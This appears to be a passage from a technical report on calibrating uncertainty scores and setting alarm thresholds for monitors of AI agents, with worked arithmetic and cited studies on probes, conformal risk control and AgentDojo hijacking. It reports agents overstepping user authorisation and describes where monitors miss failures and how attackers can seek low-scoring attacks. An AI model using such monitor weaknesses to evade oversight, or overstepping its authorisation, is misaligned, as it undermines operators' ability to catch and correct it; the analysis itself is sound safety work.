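The measures also disagree on real models. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to state their confidence on two sets of multiple-choice maths questions. GLM-4 had higher AUCs than GLM-Z1, its counterpart that reasons at length before answering (0.681 against 0.633 on one set, 0.794 against 0.783 on the other). But GLM-4 had the worse Brier scores, 0.256 against 0.216 and 0.131 against 0.095. Yoon and colleagues found that models like GLM-4 tend to state 95% when the answer they worked out is among the options, and 85% when it isn't and they have to pick the closest one. Those two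 values are enough to rank many wrong answers below right ones, but 85% is far too high for an answer the model has just failed to find. (Part of the difference in Brier scores may simply reflect how many questions each model got right.)

### When a review pays

An operator who knows what a review costs needs the risk itself, not just the order. Suppose a review costs c and prevents a loss L if the case is a failure. At a risk of p, the review saves p × L on average, so it pays when

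p > c / L

If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $5,000, a case is worth reviewing when its risk of failure is above a threshold of 0.1%. A case with a risk of 0.5% carries an expected loss of $25, so it should be reviewed. If the detector's estimates are all ten times too low, it puts that risk at 0.05%, which implies an expected loss of only $2.50, and nobody reviews the case. The rule assumes that every failure costs the same and that reviewers never miss one. If they miss half, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

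An operator without calibrated probabilities could still use a set of labelled cases to find the score above which review is worthwhile. This requires measuring the failure rate around that score, which is calibration at a single point. It also takes a lot of data when review is worthwhile at such a low failure rate. If 3,000 labelled cases around some score include no failures, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 0.1%.

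People who read a risk estimate and then decide for themselves may need something other than calibration. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. It argues that calibration measures may be the wrong target for tools that assist people. The argument explicitly excludes autonomous agents, and it applies only weakly to a program that compares a risk estimate with c/L.

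### Risks far below 10%

ECE with ten equal-width bins provides almost no information about the accuracy of risk estimates near 0.1%, because every estimate below 10% falls into the same bin. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 cases. It assigns a risk of 0.05% to half of them, whose true failure rate is 0.5%, and 1.95% to the other half, whose true rate is 1.5%. The average estimate and the failure rate in the bin are both 1%, so the ECE is 0. The AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, since the riskier half has the higher score. But an operator with a review threshold of 0.1% reviews only the second half. The 25 failures in the first half cost $125,000, while reviewing that half would have cost $25,000.

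Narrower bins would expose this example, but an average over all cases can still hide a large error at low risks. Most researchers would be pleased with an ECE of 0.01, which is ten times the threshold.

Stated confidence is usually too coarse to express such risks. The models tested by Yoon and colleagues had to choose one of ten ranges, the highest of which was "almost certain" (90% to 100%). Letting models choose any number doesn't help much. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that on one task, 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those stated by reasoning models. A model that states its confidence in steps of 5% can't express a risk between 0 and 5%, and 5% is already fifty times the threshold.

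### A test on medical images

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of ranking and calibration. It tests eight uncertainty methods on visual question answering (VQA), using 12 models that accept both images and text. The 1,680 multiple-choice questions are split equally among eight types of image, including MRI and CT scans, X-rays and microscope slides of tissue, with 210 questions for each type. The questions were hard for the models, whose accuracies ranged from 34% to 47%.

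The best method for ranking was also one of the cheapest. It uses only the probability of the letter that marks the chosen option, and it was among the top methods on 11 of the 12 models. Its calibration was much less consistent. The table compares it with whichever method had the lowest ECE on the same model:

| Model | AUC, option letter | ECE, option letter | Lowest ECE of any method | AUC of that method |
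|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.439 | 0.533 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.187 | 0.542 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.598 | 0.346 | 0.108 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.720 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.642 | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.633 |

On MedGemma-27B, two methods with nearly the same AUC had calibration errors of 0.53 and 0.19. On the largest Qwen model, the option letter was best for ranking and close to the best for calibration, so one method can do well at both. With GPT-4.1-Mini, all eight methods had an ECE between 0.39 and 0.43. The cause seems to be the model rather than the methods, and Fazla and colleagues suspect that its later training made its probabilities too confident.

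Some of these errors come more from the conversion to a 0–1 scale than from the methods. Semantic entropy, for instance, can exceed 1, so Fazla and colleagues divided each score by a value close to the highest one seen on 1,000 separate questions. This conversion does not ensure that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk, and a better conversion could lower the ECE without changing the AUC.

Differences between types of image are harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the MRI questions correctly, and its uncertainty scores had their best ranking and calibration on those questions. On tissue slides and endoscopy, where its accuracy was only 32% and 34% respectively, every method had an AUC of about 0.6 or less and the ECE was around 0.4. The scores therefore worked worst on the images where the model most needed checking. Accuracy and AUC had a correlation of at least 0.5 in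 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method, although each correlation is based on only eight types of image and a few were negative.

#### Removing the right answer

Fazla and colleagues then changed the questions in two ways. In the first, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the correct one. Accuracy dropped by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and calibration changed little. In the second, they replaced the correct option with the new one, so that "none" became the right answer. Accuracy dropped by 12 to 33 points, and the ECE rose in all 96 combinations.

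These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the option-letter score:

| | Original question | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.2% | 9.5% |
| ECE | 0.211 | 0.543 |
| AUC | 0.636 | 0.484 |

The model's average uncertainty fell by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though it was wrong nine times out of ten. The crude conversion can't be the reason, because it was the same for both versions of the questions. Real questions rarely lose their correct answer in quite this way, but a doctor can easily ask about a list of diagnoses that doesn't include the right one.

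The study also found that uncertainty on the original question predicts which of a model's correct answers will turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the option-letter score predicted this with an AUC of 0.798 when "none" was an additional option and 0.648 when it replaced the correct option. The figures for GPT-4.1-Mini were 0.773 and 0.626. So the score gives some information about how fragile an answer is, even though it doesn't rise when the answer becomes wrong.

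Fazla and colleagues don't consider this reliable enough to predict individual flips. An operator could also test for fragility directly, without knowing the right answer, by adding a "none" option and checking whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Temperature scaling

Recalibration replaces a detector's estimates with better ones, using labelled cases that the developer has kept aside. The best-known method is temperature scaling. For a detector with two outcomes, it first converts the estimated risk p to log-odds, z = ln[p / (1 − p)], then divides by a constant T and converts back:

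recalibrated risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

The developer chooses the T that makes the observed outcomes on the labelled cases most probable. If T is above 1, every estimate moves towards 50%.

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) applied this to a small model trained to recognise hallucinated answers, and the best value of T was 1.69. With that value, the formula changes the estimates as follows:

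| Original risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

Temperature scaling does not change the order of the questions here, so the AUC was 0.977 both before and after. With three or more options, it can change the order of two questions, though it never changes which option the model prefers. Chundru and Biswas do not report calibration error, so their experiment confirms that the ranking stayed the same but does not show how much the probabilities improved.

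Temperature scaling can correct a detector that is too confident or too cautious across the board, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. But it applies a single adjustable number to the whole range of risks, so it corrects low risks properly only if the detector is miscalibrated there in the same way as in the middle of the range. The labelled cases seldom include enough failures at low risk to check this. Scaling also greatly changes which cases the operator has to review. Before scaling, a case with an estimated risk of 0.1% was right at the review threshold. Afterwards, a case goes unreviewed only if its original estimate was below about 1 in 117,000.

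A change in the base rate also makes a detector miscalibrated, although it doesn't change the AUC. Half of the answers in the test by Chundru and Biswas were hallucinated. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on such a mix and is then used where only 2% of answers are hallucinated but the answers are otherwise similar, only about 16% of the cases with an estimated risk of 90% will be failures. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the estimates with arithmetic. Changing the temperature T can't correct them, because it leaves an estimate of 50% at 50%, and the true risk of those cases is now 2%.

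Other changes are harder to correct. The formula uses only the original score, so it turns 10% into 21% for any kind of question, including a new kind on which half of the answers with that score fail. If the ranking breaks down, rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot restore it. When Chundru and Biswas applied their detector to biomedical claims, its AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.515, which is close to chance, although the figure is rough because there were only 106 test cases. If a score carries no information, recalibration can at best give every case the base rate.

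Researchers often skip this test. Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods for language models. In 19 of them, the method had parameters to learn from labelled data, but only 10 of those 19 tested it on data unlike the data used for fitting. None of the 22 benchmarks the papers shared involved decisions where a mistake would have undesirable consequences, so good calibration on them is weak evidence of good calibration in high-stakes use.

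### Reasoning models

There is a theoretical reason to expect reasoning models to be badly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that learning to predict text should leave a model calibrated on familiar kinds of question, meaning that an answer it would give 70% of the time is right about 70% of the time. Reasoning models, however, are trained further with reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before answering. The argument doesn't extend to either case, and the paper predicts that either can break calibration.

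Experiments give a more favorable picture of reasoning models, at least for stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of confidence, including ECE, Brier score and AUC. On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. Both answered about 72% of the questions correctly, so the reasoning version's better calibration was not just a result of knowing more.

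Michael and colleagues found a similar gap on a task where they could calculate the true probabilities. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The correct probability comes from life tables. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good.

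But the stated confidence of all these models changed too little with difficulty. When the guess had to be within one year, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the average stated confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. A monitor that relied on these confidence levels would send too many easy cases to review and too few hard ones. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

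Mei and colleagues are more pessimistic. They tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found them well calibrated on two older benchmarks but clearly overconfident on three harder ones, where wrong answers often came with a stated confidence above 85%. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less so than its non-reasoning counterpart.

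More reasoning improved calibration when it led to more correct answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, and the ECE fell by 5.5 points. On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, longer reasoning raised the ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, and the increase means that the models became more confident in wrong answers, whether the same ones or new ones.

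Mei and colleagues also gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Scores based on token probabilities react differently. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which covers models that work with images, reports that reasoning worsened the calibration of a token-probability score in most tests. For one model on visual maths problems, the score's ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 combinations of model and dataset where a comparison was possible. Without reasoning, the token-probability score had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 combinations, and with reasoning, agreement did.

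Michael and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Once the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Its probability measures how well the answer follows from the preceding text, much like the polarised verdicts of the safety classifiers that reasoned first. Sampling the whole reasoning again can lead the model to a different answer. A developer who switches a monitored model to reasoning may therefore have to change the uncertainty score, and any recalibration fitted to the old score would then no longer apply.

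## Setting an alarm threshold that holds in use

An operator can choose a threshold by how many false alarms it raises, even if the score can't be trusted as a probability. They decide what counts as one case, choose a limit on false alarms, set the threshold using labelled cases not used to build the detector, and test the alarm on new cases. A detector with an excellent AUC can fail at any of these steps.

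### What counts as one case

An agent monitor's false positive rate depends on whether the operator counts steps or whole tasks. Suppose a monitor scores every step of an agent's work, and each acceptable step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm. If the steps are independent, a harmless task of ten steps gets through without an alarm with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. The other 40.1% of harmless tasks raise at least one false alarm. For n steps with a false positive rate of p each, the formula is

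false positive rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

The steps of one task are rarely independent. If something in the user's request raises a monitor's score, the monitor may flag every step that follows. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without assuming independence, we know only that the alarm rate per task lies between p and n × p, where p is the rate per step and n is the number of steps. With ten steps at 5% each, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

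One remedy is to divide the false-alarm budget by the number of steps. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step keeps the rate for ten-step tasks at or below 5% however the steps are related, but this is often stricter than necessary. It is usually better to score each task by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold on these task scores, because they already reflect how the steps depend on each other.

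The right unit also depends on what the alarm does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can block a programming agent's action before the agent carries it out. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these mistakes were independent, about a third of harmless tasks with 100 calls would have at least one false block. Ending the task each time would make the product very annoying, so the system only tells the agent to find another way, and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

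A false block therefore disrupts only one action, while an interruption disrupts a session. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if the blocks were independent. But an agent that has just been blocked may well try something similar, so we can't work out from the 0.4% how often the system interrupts people needlessly. At Gusto, one of the customers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions included a block. Sessions are a more useful unit, but this figure includes justified blocks as well as false ones.

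### The budget

Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent tasks a day and its reviewers can check 50 alarms. If failures are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the monitor can raise false alarms on only about 0.5% of tasks. If each task has ten independent steps, the false positive rate per step can be only about 0.05%.

People may be able to open more alarms than they can judge well. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task with an agent that asked for permission to run commands, and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The exact percentages may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, and Anthropic was comparing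 them with its own product. The decline is still a good reason to set the alarm budget well below what reviewers could get through in a day.

### How many cases certify a threshold

A threshold chosen to flag 5% of a sample of acceptable cases can flag more than 5% of them in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, chose thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 acceptable cases. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false positive rate of 5% or less. Cross-validation, which splits the sample into parts and averages the results, did no better. The threshold ends up too low when the highest scores in a sample happen to be lower than usual.

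A certified threshold has only a small chance, usually 5%, of exceeding the budget. The strictest one a sample can supply is the highest score among its n acceptable cases. This threshold exceeds a 5% budget only if none of the n cases comes from the top 5% of all acceptable scores. If the cases are independent, the probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, so we need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

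The smallest sample that works has 59 acceptable cases. With a smaller sample, this method can't certify any threshold at all. Other budgets need other minimums, again at 95% confidence:

| False-alarm budget | Independent acceptable cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the minimum is 3 divided by the budget.

Setting the threshold with the minimum of 59 scores makes the alarm miss failures it could have caught. A threshold at the highest of the 59 gives a true false positive rate of 1.7% on average (1/60), about a third of the 5% budget. The detector in the section on rare failures, with an AUC of 0.95 and normally distributed scores, would catch 75% of failures at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 58% at 1.7%.

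A larger sample allows a lower threshold. If a of the n acceptable cases score above it, the chance that the true rate exceeds a budget α is at most

Σ C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to a

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. For a 5% budget, this permits one case above the threshold in a sample of 100 and 11 in a sample of 372.

The cases used to set the threshold have to be independent in the unit the operator cares about, such as tasks or sessions. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent cases, and neither are sessions generated from one template. A company with millions of logged steps may therefore have few usable cases.

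The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about missed failures. If an alarm catches none of 38 independent failures, its true detection rate could still be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, because an alarm with that rate would miss all 38 with probability (1 − 0.076)³⁸, or about 5%. If it catches all 38, the true rate could be as low as 92.4% at the same confidence level.

Failures are usually much harder to collect than acceptable cases. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of its agent overstepping what the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

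### Activation probes as alarms

Gao applied this procedure to activation probes in four tests. These probes predict things other than whether an answer is wrong, but turning an uncertainty score into an alarm would require the same steps.

- *Models Under Pressure*: recognise requests where the stakes are high, from the request alone.
- *LASR*: predict whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything.
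- *AgentDojo*: predict whether an agent that has just read an attacker's planted instructions will carry them out.
- *ST-WebAgentBench*: predict whether a web agent will fail at its task, before each action.

In each test, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that had only the text (and, in AgentDojo, details such as the tools involved), and with a combination of the two. For *LASR* and *AgentDojo*, the text monitor also included forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, so it was a serious competitor. Gao set the thresholds at 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10%, then applied them to the test data. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the false positive rate on the test data:

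| Test and monitor | AUC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Under Pressure*, text | 0.940 | 37.8% / 0.3% | 66.6% / 5.0% |
| *Models Under Pressure*, text and probe | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| *LASR*, text | 0.899 | 61.3% / 4.7% | 74.1% / 11.8% |
| *LASR*, text and probe | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| *AgentDojo*, text | 0.786 | 5.3% / 2.7% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
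| *AgentDojo*, probe on the last token | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| *AgentDojo*, text and probe | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| *AgentDojo*, probe on average activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 10.5% / 0% |

(In the first four rows, a "failure" is simply a high-stakes request or a refusal, the event the monitor is meant to flag.)

The probes clearly helped in the first two tests. At the 5% budget, adding the probe raised the share caught by 26.5 percentage points on *Models Under Pressure* and by 10.6 on *LASR*. At the 10% budget, the gains were 7.6 and 4.1 points, though the 7.6-point gain could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat understates the probe's value, because on *LASR* the probe and text monitor together caught more than the text monitor alone while raising fewer false alarms.

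Gao had required an alarm to catch at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. For *Models Under Pressure*, the small calibration sample may explain part of the shortfall. It had only 69 acceptable cases, so for the 5% budget Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which gave a false positive rate of 0.7%. For *LASR*, the sample had 372 cases and the problem lies more in the ranking, since even an uncertified threshold aimed at a false positive rate of exactly 5% caught only 74.8%.

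In *LASR*, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762 requests, the combined monitor still caught 70.7% at the 5% budget, 8.3 points more than the text monitor, so the overlap doesn't account for the gain.

#### The hijacked agent

For *AgentDojo*, the unit was one security case, which the agent attempted ten times. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case, and an alarm on any hijacked attempt counted as a catch. The test had 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one hijacked attempt; 31 cases had both.

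The probe on average activations had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget. The two results are not fully comparable, because Gao computed the AUC over single attempts and the detection rate over cases. But a developer who had only the AUC would probably have thought the probe worked well.

The other three monitors exceeded the 10% budget, with false positive rates between 18.7% and 20.0%, although their thresholds had passed at 95% confidence. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe on the last token would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising that many false alarms. The text monitor exceeded the budget by a similar amount, so the mismatch isn't limited to probes. False alarms can also concentrate in one part of an agent's work. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on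 tasks in Slack, a messaging program.

The result depends heavily on counting ten attempts as one case. When Gao kept one attempt per case and set the thresholds again, the text monitor caught 36% of hijacked cases at the 5% budget, up from 5%, though that test had only 14 such cases. An operator whose agent tries each task once therefore can't use the figures for ten attempts.

*ST-WebAgentBench* had only 23 independent acceptable cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% false positive budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, even though the probe's AUC was 0.874. Without a threshold the alarm never goes off, so its false positive rate of 0% is not evidence that it works well.

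Gao explicitly does not claim that activation monitors always fail, and their gains over the text monitors support that caution. All four tests used fairly small models, and the two agent tests had fewer test cases than Gao had set in advance. The results are better evidence that a monitor with a good AUC can still make a bad alarm than of how often this happens.

In a further experiment on *LASR*, the probe became more useful even though its AUC fell. Training it to rank well at false positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao calls this experiment exploratory, with good reason, since a similar attempt for the 5% budget cut the share caught from 71.9% to 57.4%.

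### Conformal risk control

A certified threshold makes it unlikely that the true false positive rate exceeds the budget. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the rate within the budget on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, applied this method to a monitor that scores a text as the model writes it.

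Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose suspicion score crosses the threshold, and any alarm during an acceptable text makes that text one false alarm. The calibration therefore already allows for accumulation over steps. To set the threshold, the operator takes n acceptable texts, counts the number a that would raise an alarm at each possible threshold, and picks the lowest threshold with

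(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The formula follows from exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration texts and the new text would not change the probability of any set of scores. The new text's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it raises an alarm only in the top a + 1 places.

For a 5% budget, 19 acceptable texts are enough, since (0 + 1)/20 is exactly 5%. With 59 texts, the method allows two above the threshold, whereas the certified threshold allows none. The lower threshold catches more failures, but there is a 43% chance that its true false positive rate is above 5%. An operator has only one calibration sample, so a guarantee that holds on average over all possible samples may not be enough. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter version, which keeps an upper confidence bound on the false positive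 rate within the budget. They recommend it when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough cases to calibrate on.

#### Results

They compared both versions with e-valuators, which train a separate estimator for every step and then run a sequential hypothesis test. Two language models wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of its answers right, and Mistral 7B got 26%. A third model, trained to rate solution steps, scored each one.

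Both versions stayed within their budgets, while one of the two e-valuators exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but later. The simple thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution on average, which leaves more time to stop a harmful output. The calibration and test problems came from the same dataset, so the experiment confirms that the method works when its assumption holds but doesn't test what happens when the assumption fails.

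A monitor can keep to the budget and still miss many failures. The monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful texts, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples. They caught less than 80% of the failures in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies and a general-purpose safety classifier supplied the scores.

For Mistral's maths solutions, Schirmer and colleagues also used an uncertainty score based on the probability of the least likely token in each step. At a false positive rate of about 30%, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, whereas the trained rater caught more than 90% and random scores would have caught 30%. Token probabilities may still be useful where a second model is too expensive, but changing the threshold cannot make them better at distinguishing wrong solutions from correct ones.

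The same method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. The operator calibrates on examples of failure and raises the threshold only as far as the permitted miss rate allows. Permitting a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 such examples. The method doesn't control the false positive rate, which was high in the maths experiment when the permitted miss rate was low.

#### Where exchangeability fails

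Exchangeability fails whenever new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases, for example when a company adds a tool to its agent, opens the service to another country, or has users who reword their requests after being blocked. Certified thresholds are just as vulnerable and, as Gao notes, also require the cases to be independent. Attackers can especially undermine guarantees about missed failures, because they can look for attacks that get low scores.

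### When the questions change

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty methods carry over from one dataset to another. They used 500 questions to set thresholds that would catch a target share of wrong answers, then applied those thresholds to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They repeated this for every target from 0% to 100% and averaged the gap between the target and the share actually caught.

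The table gives this average gap in percentage points. The 500 questions came from TriviaQA itself, Natural Questions (real Google searches), or GSM8K (school arithmetic).

| Score | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
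| 1 − average similarity | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Accuracy probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 | – | – | – |

An operator who used arithmetic questions to set a P(True) threshold for Llama, aiming to catch 60% of wrong trivia answers, might easily catch 35% or 85% instead. Semantic entropy was among the few methods whose average gap between target and actual catch rates stayed below 10 points in every column. Stated confidence did badly with Llama even when the dataset stayed the same, probably because its round numbers leave few thresholds to choose from.

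Unexpectedly, for several methods on GPT-4o-mini, thresholds from other datasets worked better than those from TriviaQA. This may be because the model gets few trivia questions wrong, so 500 of them contain too few failures to set a threshold on. If so, an operator with a strong model may have to choose between using a few failures on the kind of question the model will be asked and using more failures on other kinds.

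Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding typing errors or earlier chat messages had little effect on how well most methods ranked answers. Telling the model to answer confidently and without hesitation harmed the rankings more, especially those based on token probabilities. A company could easily add such an instruction to make its chatbot sound more helpful, without realising that it had also changed the monitor.

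### When the model changes

Updating the monitored model can make a threshold obsolete even if the users and their questions stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in twelve ways, and applied the old probes to the new activations. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of 840 tests. After fine-tuning, drops of that size occurred in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the technique.

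The change in AUC can also understate how much worse the alarm performs after an update. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but the median loss of recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10 percentage points. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median losses were 0.014 in AUC and 11.7 percentage points in recall. These recall figures are for a false positive rate of exactly 1%, so an operator who keeps the old threshold after an update may also get a different number of false alarms.

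Duan found that the information had usually shifted within the activations rather than disappeared. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes without needing labels. Certifying a threshold for a repaired probe still takes at least 299 labelled acceptable cases for a 1% budget. An operator who fine-tunes the model every month would need to score such a sample after each update.

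## Failures of unequal cost and measures that count cost

An alarm can stay within its limit on false alarms and still miss the few failures that do most of the damage. AUC doesn't measure this, because it gives every failure the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 100 failures by an agent. In 99 of them the agent writes a date in the wrong format, and the detector ranks all 99 above every acceptable case. In the other, the agent deletes a customer database, and the detector ranks it below every acceptable case. The detector correctly orders 99% of the pairs of one failure and one acceptable case, so its AUC is 0.99. The AUC would be the same if the detector had ranked the deletion above every acceptable case and one of the date errors below them.

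In general, if we sort the failures into kinds and write w for each kind's share of all failures, then

overall AUC = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + …

where each kind's AUC compares the failures of that kind with the same acceptable cases. This holds because picking a failure at random amounts to picking a kind with probability w and then picking a failure of that kind. If a detector has an AUC of 0.90 on most failures but ranks 1% of them no better than chance, its overall AUC is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.896. Nobody would notice a drop of 0.004 in a table of results. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a weighted average of the same form, so it hides severe failures in the same way.

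The weights come from the test set, which may not resemble real use. Devic and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which only 6.3% of queries were factual questions, while 17 of the 22 benchmarks they reviewed test question answering or common sense.

One could weight each kind of failure by its share of the harm instead of its share of the failures. If deleting the database does as much damage as 10,000 wrong dates, the harm-weighted AUC is 99/10,099, or about 0.01. The same ranking goes from a nearly perfect score to a terrible one entirely because of the figure of 10,000, which somebody has to justify.

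### Results for each class of severity

The remedy that needs the fewest assumptions is to sort failures by severity and report AUC and recall for each class. This requires labels such as "trivial" and "severe", but no numerical estimates of harm. In the example, the AUC is 1.0 for trivial failures and 0 for severe ones, so reporting them separately makes the problem with severe failures obvious. The false positive rate is the same for every class because all classes share one threshold and one set of acceptable cases.

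The main weakness is that severe failures are scarce. If an alarm catches all ten severe failures in a test set, its true recall on such failures could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Developers can stage more severe failures, since the AUC for a class doesn't depend on its size. But staged failures may be easier to detect than real ones, as prompted lies were in the tests by Cooney and colleagues.

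### Expected cost at a threshold

Separate results don't settle which of two alarms is better if one catches more trivial failures and the other more severe ones. Expected cost puts a price on each kind of mistake and adds up the bill at the threshold the operator plans to use:

cost = Σ (missed failures in a class × cost of each) + false alarms × cost of each

Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases, of which 990 are trivial failures costing $10 each and 10 are severe failures costing $100,000 each. A false alarm costs $5. Two alarms have the same false positive rate of 1%:

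| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial failures missed | 99 of 990 | 495 of 990 |
| Severe failures missed | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| Recall over all failures | 89.3% | 50.3% |
| Total cost | $805,940 | $209,900 |

A looks much better by recall at a fixed false positive rate, but B costs about a quarter as much.

The operator doesn't need to know exactly what a severe failure costs to choose between the alarms. B is cheaper whenever a severe failure costs more than $660, so people who put the cost at $10,000 and people who put it at $10 million should both choose B. Disagreement about the cost affects the choice only if some people think it might be below $660.

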